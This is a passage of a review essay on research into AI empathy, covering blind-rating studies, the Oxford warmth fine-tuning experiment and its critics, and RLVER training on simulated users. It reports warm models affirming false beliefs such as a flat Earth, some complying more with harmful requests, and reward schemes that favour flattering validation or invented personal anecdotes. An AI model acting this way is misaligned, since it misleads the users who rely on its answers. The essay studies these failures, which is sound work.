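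The label effect has held up in larger samples. CNA summarises nine studies with 6,282 people, in which participants found the same AI-generated replies less empathic and supportive when they believed an AI had written them. When they wanted emotional engagement, they preferred a human even if it meant waiting longer. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, participants gave the highest empathy ratings to chatbot replies they believed a physician had written.

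Telling people which replies came from an AI doesn't always remove the AI's advantage. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 people read about someone's experience and compared replies to it. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate even when they knew the source, and another experiment found the same advantage over trained crisis responders. However, the participants were judging support meant for somebody else, and people may be more willing to credit a machine with compassion when they aren't the ones receiving it.

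The label effect is more than prejudice, because a reply from a person shows that somebody spent time on the recipient, and an identical reply from a chatbot doesn't. Perceived empathy therefore depends partly on what people believe about the sender, so a blind test will tend to overstate how empathetic the same words seem in a product openly labelled as AI.

### Choosing a human anyway

Wenger and colleagues tested whether people would choose to receive replies from a human or an AI. In their first three studies, participants imagined themselves in a series of situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. For each one, they chose between two accurately labeled decks of replies, "HUMAN" and "AI", and then rated the reply they received. In the fourth study, participants described six situations from their own lives, chose a source for each,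 and later received real replies to up to two of them.

| Study | Participants | Writers of the human replies | Human chosen | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | Undergraduate research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 | Undergraduate research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 | Crisis responders and other highly rated writers | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 | Online workers, each answering one participant | 58.4% | 0.26 |

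Participants rated the AI replies higher in every study, on overall quality in the first and on empathy in the others, yet they chose humans more often than chance. Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox". The preference for humans was fairly mild, and in two of the studies about a quarter of participants picked AI most of the time.

The fall from 0.83 to 0.18 is perhaps the most informative result. GPT-4o comfortably beat research assistants who had to answer 20 invented situations twice each, but AI replies kept only a small lead over those of selected writers and crisis responders. Wenger and colleagues attribute the fall to the better human replies, although the third study also used new situations, half of them happy. How AI replies compare with human ones depends heavily on who writes the human replies, and none of these studies included a friend or partner who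 knew the recipient.

Participants saw only replies from the source they had chosen, so they may have picked AI for the problems where they expected it to do well. This probably doesn't fully explain AI's higher ratings, since Yin, Jia and Wakslak assigned replies at random and also found an advantage for AI.

A popular explanation for why people prefer human empathy is that it takes effort, which signals that the recipient matters. Participants did rate replies higher when they seemed more effortful, and the link was generally stronger for human replies. But they thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. They may have answered as if the AI were a person, or judged effort by how much care the text seemed to contain. In the Penn State interview *Why do people prefer human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher?* (2026), Wenger suggests that AI empathy may be most valuable when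 no human is available, a situation his study didn't test because participants had to choose between two decks.

### Service chatbots that voice empathy

Customer service is a harder test for empathetic wording because the customer usually wants something fixed. Elizabeth Han, Dezhi Yin and Han Zhang studied it in "Bots with Empathy", a paper in *MIS Quarterly*. According to the University of South Florida's *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions* (2026), they ran three experiments, at least one with a live chatbot built on a language model, to see how customers react when a chatbot acknowledges and mirrors their negative emotions.

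The empathetic messages often made things worse by triggering psychological reactance, the irritation people feel when something threatens their sense of control or crosses a boundary. Customers disliked the idea that a machine could recognise and respond to their emotions. They judged the chatbot less competent, rated the service lower and were less satisfied. The University of South Florida reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so it's hard to say how much a company would lose by using such a chatbot.

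Earlier work by the same researchers suggests that the cause of the anger matters. *Chatbot Empathy in Customer Service* (Han, Yin and Zhang, 2022) proposed that empathy about a bad purchase makes a chatbot seem warmer and improves ratings of the service, whereas empathy about the chatbot's own failure makes it seem less competent and lowers them. The researchers describe their laboratory evidence for both claims as suggestive. The difference is plausible because "I understand how frustrating this is" sounds hollow from a chatbot that has repeatedly failed to understand an order number.

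These results are compatible with the medical ones because the comparisons differ. In the Reddit study, health professionals judged replies from a chatbot and from physicians without knowing which was which. The service experiments tested how empathetic messages affected customers who knew they were dealing with a chatbot. The service experiments are therefore closer to a test of what surface-level training changes, although they didn't train a model either.

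A high rating in a blind comparison is good evidence that readers found one text more caring than another, which matters to a hospital deciding whether to let a model draft messages for staff to check. The rating is much weaker evidence that the reply met the need behind the question, because the person who asked it usually took no part. The fourth study by Wenger and colleagues gives better evidence of this, because people rated replies to their own situations. But they had been asked for situations in which they would appreciate empathy, so the human and AI writers knew in advance what kind of reply to give. A deployed chatbot has to work that out from the message, often over several turns, which is what the HEART comparison examines. A rating taken straight after reading also can't show whether someone got better, which is a question for clinical studies of therapy chatbots.

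## The Oxford experiment: warmth training and factual errors

A reply can sound caring and still be wrong, and the Reddit comparison of ChatGPT with physicians did not check accuracy separately. Ibrahim and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute measured accuracy directly by training five language models to sound warmer, asking them questions with known answers, and counting the extra mistakes. Their study, published in *Nature* in April 2026, is probably the strongest evidence that a surface-level empathy method can make a model less accurate. Other researchers have since disputed how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the warmth.

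### Training five models to sound warmer

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had donated. Ibrahim and colleagues removed explicit material and sorted the rest into six types: factual, technical, creative, advice, refusals and other. They sampled equally from each type so that training wouldn't skew the models towards one kind of task or make them worse at refusing harmful requests. This gave them 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies.

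GPT-4o then rewrote every reply in a warmer style. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) reprints the prompt, which describes an assistant that writes like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", with reassurance, validation of feelings, informal language and an inclusive "we". GPT-4o was also told to preserve the meaning, content and factual accuracy of each original. The Oxford team checked this by comparing 50 random rewrites with the originals.

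Most of the six conversation types have little to do with feelings, so the models learned to sound friendly while explaining code or history but had few examples from which to learn when a person needs comfort.

The five models were Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. Ibrahim and colleagues trained them for ten epochs (complete passes through the data), saved versions along the way, and scored each version's warmth on 1,500 new prompts. Their metric, SocioT Warmth, relies on GPT-2, a small and old language model. In simplified form, the score of a reply *y* is:

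log *p*(*y* | "My friend said") − log *p*(*y* | "The stranger said")

A reply scores highly for warmth if GPT-2 assigns it a higher probability when the speaker is a friend than when the speaker is a stranger. The full metric also uses other warm speakers, such as a mentor, and cold ones, such as an examiner. Scores rose steeply for two epochs and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models from the second epoch. More training would have risked damaging the models more generally without adding much warmth. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer than the originals.

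### More errors, especially with sad users

The researchers used four sets of questions. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and MedQA contains medical exam questions, which the team reworded so that the user seemed to be asking about a relative. They sampled 500 questions from each of these three. The fourth set, the disinformation part of the MASK benchmark, has 125 prompts that test whether a model will promote conspiracy theories. The models answered in free text, GPT-4o marked the answers, and human annotators checked a sample of its marking.

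The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. After warmth training, errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the disinformation prompts and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.43 points in a regression that controlled for differences between models and tasks. In their summary of the study, Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warm model might find it "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

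The team then gave each question an extra sentence about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model, or what was at stake. In half of the versions, the user also suggested a wrong answer. The gap between warm and original models changed as follows.

| What the message contains | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| An emotion (sadness, anger or happiness) | 8.87 on average |
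| Sadness | 11.9 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 on average |
| A relationship with the model | 6.55 on average |
| Deference or admiration towards the model | 5.24 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The gap in error rates between the warm and original models widened by 60% when users expressed sadness. Anger, happiness and closeness to the model made no statistically significant difference. The gap narrowed when users expressed deference, perhaps because a user who looks up to the model puts less pressure on it to agree, but the experiment didn't test this.

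The 11-point gap for false beliefs overstates the increase in sycophancy, because warm models already made about seven points more errors than the originals when the user expressed no belief. The false belief adds only about four points, which is still a meaningful increase. In the paper's illustration, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model says it is sorry they feel that way and then agrees that the Earth is flat.

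The experiment didn't test whether the warm models understood why people were writing. The sad sentences had no connection to the questions, and the researchers didn't give the users any hidden need for a model to discover. They assumed that everyone wanted a correct answer. That seems fair for a medical question, but someone who mentions despair while asking about trivia may mainly want a response to the despair. Two models that gave the same fact would get the same mark, even if only one of them noticed this.

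### Percentage points and the "10 to 30" headline

The abstract reports that error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The average increase was below 10 points on all four tasks, so this range can't describe the typical result. It most likely refers to particular models under harder conditions, such as when a user is sad and holds a false belief.

Some of the publicity was less careful. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote in their institute's announcement of the study that warm training makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate", which doesn't distinguish percentages from percentage points. *Oxford study warns ‘friendly’ AI chatbots are more likely to mislead users*, in the student newspaper Cherwell, applied the 10-to-30-point range to every model and every task, which can't be right because error rates on TriviaQA rose by an average of 4.9 points.

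These measures can give very different figures for the same effect. In the regression, the coefficient for warmth training is 0.4266, so warmth training multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by *e*^0.4266, or about 1.53. If a model gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, its odds of an error are 10/90, or 0.111. Multiplying those odds by 1.53 gives 0.170, which is an error rate of 0.170/1.170, or 14.5%. The error rate has risen by 4.5 percentage points, a relative increase of 45%, while accuracy has fallen from 90% to 85.5%, a relative decrease of 5%.

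For a model that gets 35 in 100 questions wrong, the same calculation gives an error rate of about 45%, a rise of 10 percentage points but a relative increase of only 29%. The effect therefore looks larger in points but smaller in relative terms when the questions are harder. Across the four tasks, errors rose by an average of 60.3% in relative terms, and rose most on tasks where the original models rarely failed, such as the disinformation prompts.

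The claimed increase of about 40% in how likely warm models are to affirm false beliefs is also relative. It would match the 11-point gap if the original models answered a little over a quarter of such questions incorrectly.

The researchers' wording became more cautious between versions. In a preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) wrote that optimising for warmth "undermines" reliability. In the *Nature* abstract, they wrote "can undermine", which better describes results that varied this much.

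### Four controls

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to the content of the training examples, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran four further tests.

The researchers first tested general ability and safety. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, except that Llama-8b, the smallest, lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. These results make it unlikely that training had simply damaged the four larger models' general ability or removed their safeguards. A developer who ran only these standard tests would probably have missed the problem.

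Reply length was another possible cause. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter replies tended to contain more errors. But the relationship was weak, at 0.32 points per 100 characters, so the 143-character difference should account for only about half a point. When the researchers controlled for length, the effect of warmth training fell from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

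The most important control was "cold" fine-tuning. The team had the replies in the same conversations rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, then trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than those of the original models to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of comparisons. This is good evidence that not just any fine-tuning on these conversations would have raised error rates as much.

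However, the cold control has weaknesses. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that cold replies may differ from warm ones in more than warmth. A concise, direct style could itself improve factual answers and hide some general damage from fine-tuning. They also trained the cold GPT-4o at a lower learning rate than the warm one, because cold training was less stable. They left the two smallest models, which may be the most fragile, out of the control.

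Finally, the researchers put the warmth instructions in a system prompt instead of fine-tuning the models. Accuracy still fell in many cases, though the drops were smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. The largest drops, 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, came when users expressed false beliefs. Asking a model to be warm is therefore sometimes enough to make it less accurate, even without fine-tuning.

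### Doubts about the inference

Despite these controls, the rewriting may have changed more than tone. GPT-4o was instructed to preserve content, but a friendly, informal answer can easily lose a qualification or a firm "no". Checking 50 of the 3,667 messages would reveal frequent changes of meaning but not occasional ones. The prompt also combined empathy with informality, reassurance and the manner of a close friend. The experiment can't separate the effects of these traits, so it is better evidence about a particular friendly persona than about empathy.

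Another limitation is that all five models date from 2024, and assistants have changed a great deal since. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the effect appeared in models of very different sizes and designs, which is some reason to expect it in other models. They accept that companies may use more elaborate training than theirs, but reply that many makers of companion and counselling apps will keep using simple fine-tuning because it is accessible, which seems likely.

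The tasks all have clear factual answers, whereas people often ask chatbots about their relationships or plans. The experiment could overstate the everyday risk if messages that combine a personal disclosure, an emotional cue and a factual question are rare. It could also understate the risk, because the training data was much less emotional than conversations on companion apps, and the researchers report early evidence that warm models also affirm users too readily when giving personal advice. They cite OpenAI's withdrawal of a sycophantic GPT-4o update as a sign that deployed systems already have this problem.

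Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two causes, neither of which they tested. One is that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradiction, softening bad news and telling white lies to protect a relationship. A model that learned from human text would have learned these habits together, so training that makes warm wording more probable could also make the model less likely to disagree. The researchers had predicted the drop in accuracy for this reason. The other possible cause is that people who rate replies for reinforcement learning prefer warmth to correctness when the two conflict. All five models had been through assistant training before the experiment, and warmth training might strengthen a preference they already had.

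Both explanations concern the disposition behind the model's caring words, not its understanding of what the user needs. If either is right, the link should vary with a model's earlier training, and some evidence suggests it does. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) studied models playing characters and found that more agreeable characters were more sycophantic in 9 of 13 models. In GPT-OSS 20B, however, more agreeable characters were less sycophantic, and most models were less sycophantic when playing a character than when playing none.

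### The missing no-tone control

Shi and colleagues published the most direct challenge to the Oxford study in October 2026. They argue that it needed a comparison model trained on the same conversations with their original tone. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the warm tone or the conversations themselves caused the errors. ShareGPT conversations are largely long and casual, and a model trained to imitate them may get worse at short factual questions even if the conversations aren't made warmer, a problem machine-learning researchers call distribution shift.

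They built a larger dataset of 15,870 ShareGPT conversations and made three versions of it. One kept the original replies ("no-tone"), one used the Oxford prompt to make every reply warm, and one adapted the tone to the subject. They then trained three models of about eight billion parameters on each version. The scores below are percentages, and higher is better. MASK here measures whether a model's statements under pressure still match its beliefs.

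| Test | Llama-3.1-8B: original / no-tone / warm | Qwen3-8B: original / no-tone / warm | DeepSeek-R1 (8B): original / no-tone / warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 66 / 64 / 60 | 54 / 49 / 45 | 49 / 35 / 44 |
| TruthfulQA | 74 / 65 / 65 | 82 / 73 / 76 | 73 / 70 / 71 |
| MedQA | 59 / 57 / 56 | 66 / 63 / 62 | 68 / 58 / 59 |
| MASK | 50 / 34 / 42 | 31 / 63 / 65 | 68 / 42 / 57 |

The warm models did at least as well as the no-tone models in 8 of the 12 comparisons. On the whole, the no-tone models did not stay close to the originals, as they should have if warmth caused most of the damage. Shi and colleagues conclude in their abstract that warmth "is not the root cause".

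That conclusion is too strong as an explanation of the Oxford results. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and twice the learning rate, though for one epoch instead of two, so the data may have degraded their models more. Their no-tone replies also came from the ChatGPT of 2023 or earlier, while GPT-4o rewrote the warm ones. Imitating an older model could itself make a newer model worse. The cleanest control would have GPT-4o paraphrase every reply without changing its tone, but neither team reports doing this.

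Another difference is that Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for TruthfulQA and MedQA, while the Oxford team had found the problem in free-text answers. In Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test, the model gives its opinion on politics, philosophy or language research after a user has stated a view. The original Llama already sided with the user 96% of the time, so the test could hardly have detected an increase.

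Their other experiments partly support the Oxford account. When they gave GPT-4o-mini the Oxford warmth instructions as a system prompt, its TriviaQA score fell from 73% to 62%, although this test penalises paraphrases of the right answer. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA and from 43% to 22% on a test of medical reasoning. The same prompt raised Llama's score in school mathematics from 39% to 65%, perhaps because any detailed instructions helped it organise its work. So the harm from warmth depends a good deal on the model and the task, but it isn't only a side effect of training on ShareGPT.

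Emotional messages also had mixed effects. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to 1,664 questions and tested Llama and DeepSeek models with and without further training. Honesty on MASK improved in every case, but medical reasoning got worse in five of six. The original Llama, which had no warmth training, fell the most, from 43% to 29%. It sometimes misread why the person was writing and directed them to crisis services instead of answering the medical question.

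The critique also raises doubts about SocioT Warmth, the metric the Oxford team used to choose the second epoch. Shi and colleagues asked people to rate the empathy of different replies to the same question. The metric matched their ratings of which reply was more empathetic in only 31% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-4o as a judge. A high SocioT score is therefore poor evidence that a reply is empathetic. This doesn't overturn the finding that the Oxford models became warmer, because warmth and empathy differ and human raters had confirmed the change.

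Based on the two studies together, I think the loss of accuracy comes partly from the training data in small models and partly from warmth when a model applies it everywhere.

### Attempts to keep both warmth and accuracy

Ibrahim and colleagues propose two remedies: rewarding a model for warmth and accuracy together, and training it on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. Researchers have tried related ideas, with partial success.

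The simplest approach is to tell the model which goal comes first. One of Shi and colleagues' system prompts prioritizes accuracy and allows warmth only where it doesn't interfere. Compared with a plain, unemotional prompt, it raised TruthfulQA scores from 82% to 85% for GPT-4o-mini and from 74% to 80% for Llama. It also raised empathy slightly on CounselBench, a set of mental-health questions whose answers a language model scores from 1 to 5. GPT-4o-mini went from 3.67 to 3.79 and Llama from 3.47 to 3.78. The Oxford warmth prompt raised empathy much more, to 4.34 and 4.67, but the accuracy-first prompt reduced accuracy little or not at all on most of the factual tests.

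Shi and colleagues also trained models to vary their tone. They took 4,803 examples from sources close to the subject areas of the tests and had GPT-4o write two sets of replies. One set was warm throughout. The other was direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm where a user might be wrong, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. This is a better comparison than the ShareGPT one because GPT-4o wrote both sets in answer to the same prompts.

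Uniform warmth reduced honesty on MASK in all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 points. With adaptive tone, honesty fell by 8 points in the first model, rose by 20 in the second and fell by 6 in the third. Warmth itself therefore seems to do some damage, even with more suitable training data. But the uniformly warm models did slightly better than the adaptive ones on MedQA and at least as well on TruthfulQA, so adapting the tone isn't a complete solution. The adaptive tone also depends on the subject of a message, not the person's reason for writing, so a frightened patient and a medical student who asked the same question would get the same professional tone.

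Rewarding empathy has similar problems. In a single trial run, Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. A judge model rewarded it mainly for understanding the user's perspective and addressing an unspoken need, with a smaller reward for qualities such as clarity and accuracy. Its CounselBench score rose from 3.59 to 3.92, but its TriviaQA and MASK scores each fell by about 6 points. The judge had no correct answers to compare the replies with, so the run didn't really test rewarding warmth and accuracy together. But it suggests that rewarding a model for inferring what people need won't protect factual accuracy by itself.

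Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, started with the Oxford method of warm rewriting and found that it made some models more willing to comply with harmful requests, an effect the Oxford team had not seen. They then rewrote the users' messages to be blunt and sceptical and the assistant's replies to be warm and calming, so that the training data included warmth in conversations where people don't simply agree.

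Across four models, this training produced safer behaviour than the generic warm rewriting, and the models still sounded warmer than the originals. Rewriting only the users' messages also improved safety but lost the gain in warmth. The results are encouraging for developers who worry that friendly models will go along with anything. However, Cheung and Yang measured warmth with a version of SocioT and didn't test whether the models corrected false beliefs. General knowledge scores fell modestly in all four models.

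Other researchers intervene in the model's activations, which could work if the model represents warmth and sycophancy separately enough to change one without the other. Results on sycophancy itself are encouraging. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) identifies separate directions for agreeing with false claims and agreeing with true ones. Steering along the first changed sycophancy but barely affected genuine agreement. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that ready-made directions for roles such as a sceptic can control sycophancy about as well as directions built for that purpose.

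Warmth has proved harder to separate from sycophancy. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 2, a model from 2023. It scored 85% for sycophancy and 61.5% for warmth before steering. Steering the model away from sycophancy lowered that score to 46% but also cut warmth to 26.5%. Also steering it towards warmth barely helped, because the two directions overlap and the adjustments partly cancelled out.

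Their solution is a change of coordinates. Suppose *u*₁ is the direction for sycophancy and *u*₂ the direction for warmth. They write the model's activation as

*h* = *c*₁*u*₁ + *c*₂*u*₂ + *r*

where *r* is everything that the two directions don't cover. They can then lower *c*₁ and raise *c*₂ without either change altering the other number. With this method, sycophancy fell to 51.5% and warmth recovered to 43%, compared with 30% when they simply added the two pushes. The model was much less sycophantic than at the start, but it was also less warm. Ogasawara and colleagues think that some of the lost warmth is intrinsically tied to sycophancy. It may be so in this model, although pushing warmth up on its own left sycophancy almost unchanged, at 84.5%.

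## RLVER: rewarding a model for improving a simulated user's mood

Researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent tried to train models on how their replies affect the user, whereas the Oxford team trained models to write warmly without training on that effect. Tencent's system, RLVER (reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards), has a model talk to a simulated user, tracks the user's mood, and rewards the model according to the user's mood at the end. Each simulated user also has a reason for talking that is hidden from the model, so in principle RLVER rewards a model for working out that reason as well as for sounding kind.

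### SAGE: simulated users with hidden intentions

The simulated users come from SAGE, a framework for testing chatbots that Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*. A language model, by default DeepSeek-V3, plays a character whose description has four parts. The persona covers the character's age, job, hobbies and way of speaking. The background describes what happened to them, who was involved and what they have already tried. The goal is their overt purpose in the conversation, usually a heart-to-heart talk. The hidden intention is what they privately want from it.

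A language model writes the persona and background from random seeds, such as personality keywords and things the character might say to a friend. The background includes rules about which kinds of reply raise or lower the character's mood. RLVER uses 500 scenarios for training and another 100 for testing. The scenarios cover eight hidden intentions.

| What the simulated user privately wants | Training scenarios | Test scenarios |
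|---|---|---|
| Agreement that they did nothing wrong | 66 | 11 |
| Guidance in reflecting on the incident and growing from it | 66 | 13 |
| A critical analysis of the underlying problems | 66 | 12 |
| Deep empathy and not just comfort | 64 | 13 |
| Someone to listen while they pour out their feelings | 63 | 12 |
| An analysis of why other people acted as they did | 60 | 11 |
| Advice that really helps with the difficulty | 58 | 15 |
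| Sincere praise for specific things they did | 57 | 13 |

After each reply, the simulator assesses what the reply was meant to express, whether it fits the hidden intention, and what this character would think and feel on reading it. It then changes the emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points in either direction. In a separate step, it writes the character's next message in a tone that suits the new score. The character may hint at their needs but must not reveal the hidden intention. At 100 the character says thank you and goodbye, and at a very low score they leave.

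"Mood" is a slight simplification, because the simulator's prompt defines the score as a mixture of emotion and participation, which shows whether the character is enjoying the conversation and engaged in it. How much people enjoy a conversation doesn't always match how much it helps them, so the score is closer to a measure of satisfaction at the end of a chat than of wellbeing.

### Training on the final score

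Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, turned this test into a training environment. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model that had no special training in emotional support. The model holds a batch of conversations with different simulated users, and each conversation earns a single reward:

*r* = *e*<sub>T</sub> / 100

Here *e*<sub>T</sub> is the emotion score at the end. The model has no example replies to imitate.

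Suppose a simulated user is angry that her sister hasn't called in the five weeks since their mother's funeral, and privately wants to hear that she has done nothing wrong. Her score starts at 50. The model writes that the silence must be painful, and the score rises to 56. She admits that she hasn't called her sister either. The model replies that she had enough to cope with and it wasn't her job to call, which raises the score to 65. It adds that anyone would be angry, and she ends the conversation with a score of 72, so the model's reward is 0.72.

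In another run, the model answers her admission by pointing out that her sister has lost her mother too and may be waiting for her to ring. The score falls from 56 to 48. The same closing line about anger raises it to 52, so the reward is 0.52. Training would therefore favour telling her that ringing wasn't her job.

If her hidden intention is instead to reflect on her own part in the quarrel, the remark about her sister might raise the score from 56 to 64, while the reassurance might lower it to 51. To do well with both versions of this user, the model has to notice which one it is talking to. This is the method's main attraction, and few datasets that teach supportive wording by example create nearly as much pressure to do this. But if the messages contain too few clues, the model can only learn what pleases the average user. The reward also doesn't depend, in either version, on whether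 the sister is really waiting for a call.

Wang and colleagues tried two common training algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) compares each outcome with a learned estimate of how well things should have gone, and limits how far one update can move the model. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) instead runs several conversations from the same starting point, four in this case, and compares them with one another. In its standard form, run *j* receives the advantage

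*A*<sub>j</sub> = (*r*<sub>j</sub> − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four runs with the validation-seeking user received rewards of 0.72, 0.60, 0.56 and 0.52, the mean would be 0.60 and the standard deviation about 0.075. The run that reassured her (0.72) would get an advantage of about +1.6, and the run that mentioned her sister's grief (0.52) about −1.1.

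The researchers also trained versions of the model that write out their reasoning before each reply. These versions get no reward for a conversation if they leave out the reasoning block. All versions have standing instructions to act as the user's friend, with the goal of improving the user's mood or becoming closer to them.

Wang and colleagues use "verifiable" in RLVER's name to mean that the emotion score follows a fixed procedure and comes with written reasons that a person can inspect. This makes the score more transparent than a bare number from a reward model. In mathematics, a verifiable reward means that a program can check the model's answer against a known solution. RLVER's score has no correct answer to check it against, because it is still a language model's estimate of how an imaginary person would feel.

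### Results for a seven-billion-parameter model

The Sentient Benchmark score is the average final emotion score over the 100 test scenarios. Wang and colleagues count a conversation as a success if its emotion score reaches 100 and as a failure if the score ends below 10. They also tested everyday chit-chat, in which the simulated users have other intentions, such as talking about a hobby.

| Model | Sentient Benchmark | Successes | Failures | Chit-chat |
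|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO, no reasoning | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO, with reasoning | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO, no reasoning | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO, with reasoning | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 79.9 | 51% | 4% | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 82.4 | 55% | 4% | 83.3 |

Training greatly improved results on the Sentient Benchmark. Three-quarters of the simulated users ended the conversation close to the bottom of the scale before training, and fewer than one in ten did afterwards. General ability hardly changed. The best model's score fell from 77.8 to 76.6 on a set of mathematics problems, rose from 26.7 to 28.0 on coding, and fell from 70.4 to 68.6 on instruction-following. This is somewhat reassuring, but the Oxford experiment found that models could pass standard tests like these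 while making more factual errors with emotional users.

The near-tie with GPT-4o is less impressive than it looks because Wang and colleagues trained their model on hundreds of conversations with this simulator. GPT-4o and Gemini had no training on it and had only a short prompt about being emotionally intelligent. In chit-chat, which is further from the training scenarios, the trained model still scored about 20 points below both.

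Reasoning before the reply added 17.5 points with PPO and 3.7 with GRPO. Without it, models tended to settle on safe, generic replies such as "I'm here for you". A reward based on the user's reaction therefore does not prevent stock phrases by itself. If a vague reply scores reasonably well with most simulated users, training on that reward can make it a habit, just as imitation can.

A language model also scored the trained models from 1 to 5 on several skills. With PPO, the reasoning version got 3.44 for "core insight" and 3.56 for "empathic depth", while the version without reasoning was better at practical solutions, with 3.77. On the insight scale, a reply scores 3 if it grasps the main conflict in the user's story, 4 if it connects several events into a pattern, and 5 only if it links that pattern to the user's beliefs and unmet needs. An average of 3.44 suggests that the model generally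 follows what happened and sometimes finds a pattern in it, which is progress on cognitive empathy but still some way from reliably understanding why the person is writing.

### Worse results with a stricter simulator

Wang and colleagues built a stricter simulated user because it might teach a model more. It hides its intention more carefully, reveals less of its feelings, and reacts well only if the model addresses its actual goal. When they gave both simulators the same supportive replies, the standard version's mood rose in 52.4% of cases and the strict version's in 33.1%.

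Training with the strict simulator gave worse results. The PPO model with reasoning scored 66.4 on the usual benchmark, compared with 79.2 after standard training. Without reasoning, it scored 19.8, compared with 61.7. Even on a version of the benchmark that used the strict simulator, the model trained on the easier users did better, scoring 59.6 against 44.7. The researchers explain that a weak model rarely pleases a reserved user, so it gets too little positive feedback to learn from. That seems likely, and a stronger starting model might gain more from strict users.

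The standard simulator's leniency may have raised the headline score. Wang and colleagues say that this simulator may respond well to general encouragement even when a reply misses its goal. The best model's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6 when it was tested with the strict simulator. Strict users probably give lower scores to good replies too, so leniency toward misdirected encouragement probably doesn't explain the whole 20-point drop. Still, the most successful training used the standard simulator, which was less consistent in rewarding replies that inferred the user's motivation.

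### The claim of "genuine empathy"

Wang and colleagues write that RLVER moves a model from shallow solutions to "genuine empathy". As part of their evidence, they had DeepSeek-V3 label each reply during training by strategy, using categories adapted from ESConv. They then calculated the average change in mood after each kind of reply. Praise and a category called "Deep Empathy" both became more common and began to raise the score. Deep Empathy became about eight times as frequent in the PPO model with reasoning. Advice stayed rare but went from lowering the score to raising it, which suggests that the model learned to offer it at better moments.

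"Deep Empathy" covers several quite different things:

- restating the user's problem sympathetically
- understanding the user's hidden intention
- agreeing with the user by describing what the supporter would do in their place
- telling a story from the supporter's own life

Only understanding the hidden intention clearly involves the user's underlying motivation. The published frequencies combine all four, so the eightfold rise might be mostly restatement and agreement. Stories from the supporter's own life raise a further problem, because a language model has no life to draw on. In an example from the prompt for a more detailed set of labels, the supporter recalls crying secretly under a quilt in the last year of high school. A chatbot that told this story would be making it up, yet it would receive a higher reward if the story comforted the user.

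The other evidence is a map of conversational style, on which a language model places each version of the trained system. During training, the reasoning models moved from the "solution" half of a scale to about +4 out of 5 on the "empathy" side. But the prompt defines the empathy end as prioritising emotional validation and the solution end as prioritising practical solutions, so the move shows a change of emphasis and doesn't show whether the model understands people better. The change may not even help the user, since in experiments from Manchester and Durham, specific, realistic suggestions comforted people more than validation did.

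In one sample conversation from the paper, a user's idea has been poorly received in a meeting, and their boss has said that it lacked depth. The user's hidden intention is to receive sincere praise and feel supported. After a few exchanges, the user says that they still don't feel confident. The model reasons that they need direct encouragement, then praises their courage and calls what they did "leadership". It correctly identified what the user wanted, though the clue was fairly obvious by then. But it never asked what the idea was, so it had no basis for judging whether the boss's criticism was fair. In the corresponding sample from the model without reasoning, the reply offers to "grab a bite later", which a chatbot can't do.

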